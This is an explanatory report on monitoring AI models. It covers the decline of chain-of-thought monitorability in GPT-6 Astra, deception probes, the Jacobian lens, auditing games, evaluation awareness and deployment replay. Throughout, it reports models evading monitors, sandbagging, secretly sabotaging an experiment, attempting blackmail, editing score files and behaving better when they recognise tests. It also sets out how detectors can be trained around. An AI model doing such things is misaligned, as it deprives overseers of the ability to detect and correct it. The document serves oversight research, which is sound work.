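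### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

Controllability is the share of cases in which a model obeys an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, while it solves a problem. OpenAI had earlier presented models' low controllability as reassuring for AI safety, because a model that cannot follow an instruction to change how it reasons probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's new flagship model, reported a large change in controllability.

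| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, UK AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning-only monitor caught, when the model had instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

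The institute's maths result bears directly on the argument about necessary reasoning, because fewer tasks require written reasoning as models learn to do longer calculations without it. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

OpenAI first tested Astra's monitorability without trying to make it evade the monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap usually narrowed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, but it persisted in two sets of tests. In those tests, the researchers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, and Astra justified them plausibly in its reasoning without mentioning the change.

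Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests this was because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint it had used, but in another it was because Astra hid a data leak less skilfully. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production system does, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI then ran adversarial tests, instructing Astra to misbehave and, in some cases, to avoid detection. Astra sometimes got past monitors, including parts of the production system, and in one test it became harder to catch as soon as it learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In the sabotage tests, specialised monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all the sabotage. However, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

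One adversarial test supports the idea that models find it hard to hide reasoning that they need for a task. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while it worked on software. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It solved some, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. However, the monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths, and OpenAI had not trained Astra to conceal it, so the test does not show what a model with practice could hide.

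### Why it fell

OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it released Astra. It was fairly confident that no grader had put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning.

In November 2026, a team that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The team found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The team calls these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes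 that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

This conclusion is much less hopeful than the one OpenAI reached in December 2025. The earlier finding about reinforcement learning came from two training runs, and OpenAI had said it might not hold at larger scales. If ordinary progress makes models less dependent on written reasoning, developers could lose the channel even if they never train on it directly.

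### The critics' reading

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the release irresponsible. It argued that OpenAI was calling Astra the world's most aligned model when the most important evidence for this was questionable. It quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was "deeply worried" by the trend and said that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was not encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had fallen almost to zero. He thought OpenAI had more likely suppressed specific problems than removed their cause.

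OpenAI replies that the worrying results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer rules than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the chain of thought, so a model that misbehaved equally often but wrote less about it would also receive fewer flags. Astra also improved on tests that counted forbidden actions directly, which suggests the improvement is probably at least partly real, though the simulation alone cannot show how much of it is.

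The UK AI Security Institute found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although the style was compressed and more phrases had unclear meanings, so Transformer overstates the problem when it describes Astra as "functionally illegible". The larger problem is how much of its reasoning Astra leaves unwritten. Pachocki said at the launch that OpenAI would withhold further scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, but as Transformer points out, it is unclear what that level is.

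### The dispute over recurrent depth

Some of the argument concerned Astra's architecture. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, information passes through some layers more than once before the model produces its next token. This allows more steps of unwritten reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questioned whether the technique has anything to do with the rumours that Astra hides its reasoning.

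Recurrent depth is easily confused with a more extreme design, in which a model passes its internal state from one token to the next with no fixed limit. Astral Codex Ten explains that this would worry overseers because the model's intermediate results would be lists of thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to read. With recurrent depth, a 100-layer model that runs through all its layers twice for each token doubles its opaque serial depth to 200. If it instead carries its internal state through 1,000 tokens, the depth could reach 100,000.

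Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from the more extreme design. However, depth only partly explains what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a better-trained network may do more in each layer. Astra's performance on maths without written reasoning improved more than eightfold over its predecessor's.

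In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the change in controllability. It did not make the same claim about Astra's ability to reason without writing out its steps, and the November study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability. The published evidence therefore does not establish how much recurrent depth contributed to the fall in monitorability.

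### Tracking changes of architecture

Outsiders need some access to a company to check its statement about depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies to do three things.

AI developers would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside body could verify the figures by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements, without needing to see the designs.

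They would also share their evidence about monitorability and let outside experts run further experiments. In one suggested stress test, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and monitors try to catch it. Researchers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve it, and finally train the model to evade the monitors. This training matters because a model might otherwise hide how well it can evade a monitor.

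Finally, they would publish a policy explaining which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability.

The depth figures are comparable only if everyone agrees on what counts as a readable step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a step as readable if the model first learned to produce its output there by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if developers have neither added new symbols without a human meaning nor altered the model to use the output as code for something else. Under this rule, depth has grown slowly in openly available models, roughly in line with their number of layers.

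*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a language model that does not write its text strictly one token after another, kept most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought. The paper adds that heavy reinforcement learning could make the internal states of such models much harder to read.

The main advantage of depth as a measure is that a company can calculate it before training a model, while it can still choose another design. Its main weakness is that, for the same reason, it can miss changes caused by training. Sheffield and colleagues define depth so that ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect it, even if that training makes the reasoning illegible. Depth would also stay the same if graders saw the chain of thought, or if a model learned to write less. If OpenAI is right that Astra's new control over its reasoning did not come from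 its architecture, a depth report would not have revealed it. Only direct tests of monitorability could have, and OpenAI found that Astra could lower its score on one of those tests when told to.

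## Experiments on reading a model's internal activations

GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote down almost none of its reasoning, but computing its answers still produced activations. Whoever runs a model can copy its activations while it works, whether or not it writes anything. The model ordinarily can't edit these copies, as it could a log, unless it gains access to the computers that run it.

White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, argues for white-box methods in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But FAR.AI argues that to deceive people only when it is unlikely to be caught, a model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. Overseers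 might then find this information in the model's activations even if the model never writes it.

### How a linear probe works

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The simplest white-box tool, a linear probe, looks for one pattern in these lists. Researchers build it in four steps:

1. They collect examples of text and label each one, for instance as honest or deceptive.
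2. They run the model on each example and record its activations x at a chosen layer.
3. They fit a direction w, a list of the same length as x, so that w·x is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. To calculate w·x, they multiply each number in w by the matching number in x and add the results.
4. They set a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm on new text when w·x exceeds it.

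Suppose each list has only two numbers. Two honest examples are at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two deceptive ones are at (4, 2) and (4, 4). A simple way to find w is to subtract the average of the honest examples from the average of the deceptive ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. Here w is (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). The honest examples then score 4 and 6, and the deceptive ones score 14 and 16. With a threshold of 10, a new answer at (3, 3) scores 12 and raises an alarm, while one at (2, 2) scores 8 and does not.

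Another method, logistic regression, adjusts w and a constant b until this formula fits the labels as well as possible:

P = σ(w·x + b)

P is the estimated probability that the text is deceptive, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Both methods detect any consistent difference between the two sets of examples, which may include more than deception. In the two-number example, suppose the first number measures an intention to deceive and the second measures how formal the answer is. The deceptive examples happened to be slightly more formal, so w has some weight on formality. An honest but very formal answer at (1, 8) would score 11 and raise a false alarm.

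### What counts as deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one of the best-known probes for strategic deception. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they trained it on contrasting honest and dishonest responses, fitting a logistic regression to the activations at every token of a factual response except the last five.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight probes of this general type and finds that they differ most in their training data. It also notes that some probes presented as deception detectors are, in effect, trained to detect lies, which is a different task. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request makes false statements but deceives no one, while a model that reports only its favourable test results can deceive without saying anything false.

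The labels used to train a probe are the weakest part of the method. The model may be unable to influence its activations, but the labels come from people's judgments about its behaviour, and the probe reproduces any mistakes in them. Researchers can be surest that a model is lying when they have told it to lie, but such a model may have different activations from one that deceives people for its own ends. In February 2026, FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers to discuss how to evaluate deception detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports near-unanimous agreement that any serious paper must explain how the researchers determined whether a model was actually lying.

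Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking the model "Did you lie?" after it has answered and applying the probe to its reply. The reply takes much the same form whatever the original task was, so the probe's inputs vary less. Participants at the workshop rated follow-up questions among the most informative ways to test a detector.

Better training data can remove some false alarms. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on text in eight styles. Probes trained in the standard way were fragile, but probes trained on examples in varied styles scored about 0.98 on styles that were new to them (guessing would score 0.5). The result held for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, so the fragility seems to have come from narrow training data rather than a limit of linear probes. Nobody chose the styles to defeat the probes, so this was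 a mild test.

### Probes in a working product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind, which now uses such probes in its Gemini models. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so they monitor users rather than the model's own conduct. The paper still shows how probes perform outside the laboratory and against people with reason to evade them.

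The simplest design averages the score w·x over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts but 99% of those placed among very large amounts of computer code, because the many harmless tokens lower the average. If 100 suspicious tokens each score 20 and another 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.002.

The researchers' preferred design scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts. It missed 26% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another AI model had disguised. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests and 7% of harmless questions about security.

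The alternative is to have a language model read each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a somewhat lower error score (2.04%) than the preferred probe (2.64%) on a weighted measure that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The best results came from using the probe for the clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

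A probe therefore takes little enough compute to run on everything a model does, which is true of few other monitors. The figures for disguised attacks also show that reading activations does not prevent spoofing. Users without direct access to the probe or the activations could still change the activations through their choice of words.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher.

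*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. FAR.AI cites the game as evidence for white-box methods, because the team that failed had only black-box access. But that team also lacked samples of the training data, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the other teams relied heavily on those samples. The game therefore cannot show how much the other teams gained from access to the model's internals.

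Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from one that anyone can download. After they trained it to resist questioning, black-box techniques almost never got it to reveal its objective. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited several different biases, such as citing a country's population or recommending a film. But in the original model, the same feature had been active mainly on scientific and technical text. The researchers did not know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

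*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game about detecting sandbagging, for which overseers had depended on the chain of thought. A red team produced five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead investigators, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team spent 160 person-hours examining the models with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, but classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

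The probes did better than the black-box methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, much as formality did in the two-number example, and the blue team found the results hard to trust. In a second phase, the team could train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

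This was a hard test, because the red team could train the models to defeat the investigation. The game involved only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to estimate error rates for probes. But it does show that an auditor needs to know how often a probe raises false alarms on unusual but harmless models, which is hard to measure without such models to test.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

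Human teams cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri, Ewart and their colleagues had an agent investigate each model 16 times with each of several tools. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

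With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI model wrote varied openings for the monitored model to continue as plain text. White-box tools helped on some models and not on others. On the easiest group, whose hidden behaviours came from training on documents that described them, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

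Part of the trouble was that the agent failed to use the evidence. One model was trained to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its activations contained features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, a white-box tool that pushed a model towards honesty led the model to admit to faults it did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

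These results are evidence against the idea that access to activations is enough by itself, but weaker evidence about what activations contain. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same readings. The hidden behaviours also came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

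### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a tool that does not need labelled examples of deception. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word (strictly, each token) in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly the current activations dispose the model to produce that word, now or later. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

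scores = W × J × x

Here x is the activations at one layer. J is a table of numbers that describes how a small change in x would, on average, change the final layer's activations, both at the current token and at later ones. W is the table the model uses to turn final-layer activations into scores for words. The researchers calculated J by averaging over a thousand varied prompts, so that it would reflect what the model is generally disposed to say rather than what it is about to say in one conversation. The output is a ranked list of words.

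The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns the lens finds, which they call the J-space, have a similar role in language models. When they replaced a model's "spider" pattern with its "ant" pattern while it worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model answered 6 instead of 8. This matters for monitoring because it shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer, so the lens was detecting part of its reasoning.

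Some of the readings would have been valuable to an overseer. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held it. While the model wrote the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". In the hidden-objective model that Marks and colleagues built, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version without the objective. The lens can also show that a model has recognised a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for that recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs of a staged scenario, compared with none before the patterns were removed.

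A list of words can be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared when one model inserted an invented bug into some code, when another identified search results as fabricated, and when a third was reading a made-up scenario. Only the first was misconduct. An alarm triggered by "fake" would often be false, so someone has to read the words in context. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express.

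### How far a model can influence its own activations

A model cannot edit the readout of its activations, but it can influence the activations themselves. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes telling Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. "Orange" and "fruits" appeared in the J-space, though the sentence did not mention them. When Claude was told not to think about something, the concept appeared less than when it was told to think about it, but much more than when the concept was not mentioned at all. Under these conditions, the model could add a thought more easily than it could remove one. That is encouraging for monitoring, although these models had not been trained to suppress such patterns.

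The J-space also leaves out a great deal, since it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but went on writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. The lens therefore shares a weakness with chain-of-thought monitoring, because a model may need the J-space or the chain of thought for hard reasoning but not for a habit.

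Training can change activations even if nobody trains on them. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the written reflections. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and its behaviour improved. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they helped cause it. A developer who trains a model to change what it says may therefore also change the white-box readings unintentionally.

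### Training on a detector or holding it back

Developers with a working lie detector could use its readings in training to discourage lying, or keep them for checking the finished model. Training a model directly against a probe can change the model's activations so that the probe misses what it was meant to detect, a risk that FAR.AI acknowledges.

FAR.AI still hopes that detectors will eventually be robust enough to train on, because they could then help produce honest models as well as catch dishonest ones. A developer could, for example, ask a model whether it had answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, supply the answer "yes" for it, and check whether the detector registered that answer as a lie. FAR.AI says the research is not yet at this stage.

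Researchers have given two reasons to expect that ordinary reinforcement learning will not teach a model to hide from probes. A model relies on its internal representations for its abilities, so suppressing them tends to hurt its performance. Training also puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs, which graders score directly. FAR.AI reports surprisingly little sign of hiding in its own experiments, where it trained models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

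Developers have a reason to keep a detector out of training: a clean reading is weaker evidence that a model is honest once training has rewarded clean readings. Suppose that one training run in five produces a deceptive model, and that a detector misses 10% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If developers discard every flagged model and start a fresh run, about 2.4% of the models that pass will be deceptive (0.02 ÷ 0.82). Now suppose they instead train models against the detector until all of them pass. If this training makes half of the would-be deceptive models honest and teaches the rest to evade the detector, 10% of the models that pass will be deceptive.

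On these figures, training on the detector is better only if it teaches fewer than about 12% of the deceptive models to hide. FAR.AI's two reasons suggest that this share may be small, but the detector used in training cannot measure it. To measure it, developers would need a second detector that they had kept out of training and that reads something different from the first. Otherwise, a model that had learned to hide from the first detector might also be hidden from the second.

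Such measurements are still scarce. When the workshop participants voted on whether papers should document how a detector performs under training pressure, nine of 16 chose to drop the requirement. Several argued that this was a major research question of its own, too large to demand of every paper on a new method. Until someone has answered it for a particular detector, the cautious course is to use that detector for checking. FAR.AI agrees that even a detector that is not robust can be useful for that purpose.

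### The tool as a way in

An interpretability tool takes input from the model it reads, so the model may be able to influence the tool. In *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022), Ruthenis argued that a superintelligent AI could take control of an interpretability tool by thinking in a pattern that hijacks the tool when processed. He compared this to an experiment in which people encoded malicious software in DNA and infected the computer that sequenced it. He argued that interpretability tools will be too complex for anyone to prove them free of flaws, and that a sufficiently capable AI will find the flaws.

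One commenter replied that engineers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security vulnerabilities, because it is far simpler than the AI or its training environment. The commenter argued that a tool that does nothing but shut off the power when it detects a certain plan gives the AI nothing to take over, unless it is badly designed, but accepted that the AI might still trick people into undermining the security. Ruthenis conceded that an automatic shut-off is "pretty secure", but said it would not help, because a superintelligence would make sure the tool never detected the plan.

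Ruthenis's remaining objection is now about false readings rather than a takeover. It is much the same as the objection about training on a probe, except that it assumes a system can hide its plans without practice. Experiments on present models cannot settle what a superintelligence could do, and Ruthenis agreed that his argument concerned systems beyond those models' near-term successors.

For less capable systems, the trade-off favours tools with simple outputs. A linear probe multiplies and adds a fixed set of numbers to produce one score, and as FAR.AI points out, it has no goals that a model could appeal to. An activation oracle, one of the tools tested in *AuditBench*, is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences. It can report far more than a probe can, but its readers have to trust a second language model, whose input includes the monitored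 model's activations.

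## Evaluations as a separate check

Overseers can also learn about a model without reading its reasoning or activations, by giving it a task and recording what it does. The developer chooses the task and keeps the score where the model cannot reach it, but the evaluation is an independent check only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual is spoofing the evaluation without altering any record, because the log is accurate but covers behaviour that occurs only in tests.

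Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 2% of the tasks it believes to be real, and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − r) × 2%

Evaluations understate how often an AI system misbehaves if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. For example, if it otherwise misbehaves 2% of the time and recognises 90% of tests, overseers will measure a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

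### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without saying so, and may mention the test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

Developers usually have a second model search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but this detects awareness only when the model mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an Anthropic system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests, and its successor, Opus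 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only the remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware.

Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test may prompt a suspicion that it did not have while it worked. Its activations might show whether it suspected one at the time, but to validate a tool that reads them, researchers need to know which prompts the model actually recognised as tests. To build a model that would reveal this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are under evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

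When the prompt identified the model as one of the company's, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a standard knowledge test and to 14.8% of its replies to messages from real users. It added the symbol to 5% of its answers to a well-known set of harmful requests, but to 94.3% when the prompt also described the exchange as an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten linear probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. None consistently beat chance. The symbol may partly reflect whether a prompt looks like an exam question rather than whether the model believes it is being tested, which would make the tools seem worse than they are. Still, the cues were obvious, so this should have been an easy case. The Jacobian lens has revealed test recognition in particular cases, but overseers cannot yet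 treat finding no sign of it as evidence that a model did not recognize a test.

### Awareness that grows during training

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI that found models can become more aware of being tested even if nobody trains them to. The study examined an experimental stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

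A follow-up by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), examined the broader habit of metagaming, which means reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In one scenario, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. It reasoned about evaluation more often as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block release, this increase did not occur.

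The model also came to use unexpected names for its overseers, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". Researchers found these names only by reading many transcripts, so a monitor that searched for words like "test" would have missed them.

A fall in metagaming is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of the capabilities stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

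### Whether behaviour changes

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers can keep the test the same and vary the recognition. They can add or remove remarks about testing in the model's reasoning. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of a linear probe's direction w in its activations as it works.

Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation only when it recognised a test. Steering then made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic applied the technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some staged scenarios. The blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens gave similar evidence on the same model. At least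 some of the model's good behaviour in these tests depended on knowing that they were tests.

Other results are less consistent. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of the effects varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts three further studies:

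- Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on their answers.
- Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests.
- The Apollo and OpenAI study found that reasoning about evaluation reduced covert misconduct, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from recognition.

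A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave badly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation, and it sabotaged the experiment in seven of those and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference. The researchers could not rule out that the model sabotaged the experiment because it recognized the test, since a model that believes nothing is real may see no harm in sabotage.

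Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, or have little effect. Overseers have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test, and steering is the best available method. But steering may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested, and without a reliable way to detect that belief, it is hard to confirm that steering has removed it.

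### Replaying real work

If a model cannot tell a test from ordinary work, it cannot behave differently because it recognizes the test. The most direct way to build such a test is to reuse ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for misconduct.

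OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests. The model labeled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations, such as standard sets of software problems. Searches of its reasoning also found remarks about tests and grading at similar rates in real and simulated traffic.

OpenAI can check its forecasts by counting the same kinds of misconduct after release. Half of its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, though some were much further off. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper that describes the method, covers 13 cases in which the rate of some misconduct changed by more than half. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI otherwise relies on did so in seven.

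Agents are harder to simulate because they act on live systems, where repeating their actions could do damage. OpenAI has another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model was given the original run, the code the agent had worked on, and records of earlier tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

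Replay is poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Past conversations also do not show what people will ask of a more capable model. The graders find some kinds of misconduct only by reading the chain of thought, so replay is not a separate check for these.

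Outside auditors have no access to a company's private conversations, but they can use public chats instead, with less accuracy. OpenAI's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used a public collection of chats, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks was a replay of this kind. In it, GPT-6 Astra received less than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

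This leaves out cases in which Astra recognised the test without mentioning it, but those would have to be common to explain the whole improvement. To receive 34 flags to Sol's 73, Astra would have to recognise about 55% of the simulated tasks, nearly six times as many as it mentioned. This assumes that the two models misbehave equally often when they think a task is real, that neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that Sol mentions every test it recognises. The replay was also fairly realistic, since Sol, acting as judge, picked Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra may notice flaws that Sol does not, but recognition alone probably does not explain the whole improvement. Astra's shorter reasoning, which gave the graders less to flag, could explain some of the rest.

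Astra's scores on staged tests are weaker evidence. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they were not authorised to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for this test, and cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

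Apollo Research ran its own tests of deception and sabotage. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

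Transformer makes the same objection to OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the launch, also argues that it is unjustified to treat some of the apparently better-aligned behaviour as good news rather than a warning sign. The objection is strongest for the staged tests, where recognition is common and misbehaviour fell almost to zero, and weaker for the replay, where recognition seems rarer and Astra still misbehaved. Repeating the staged tests with recognition suppressed inside Astra would help settle the matter.

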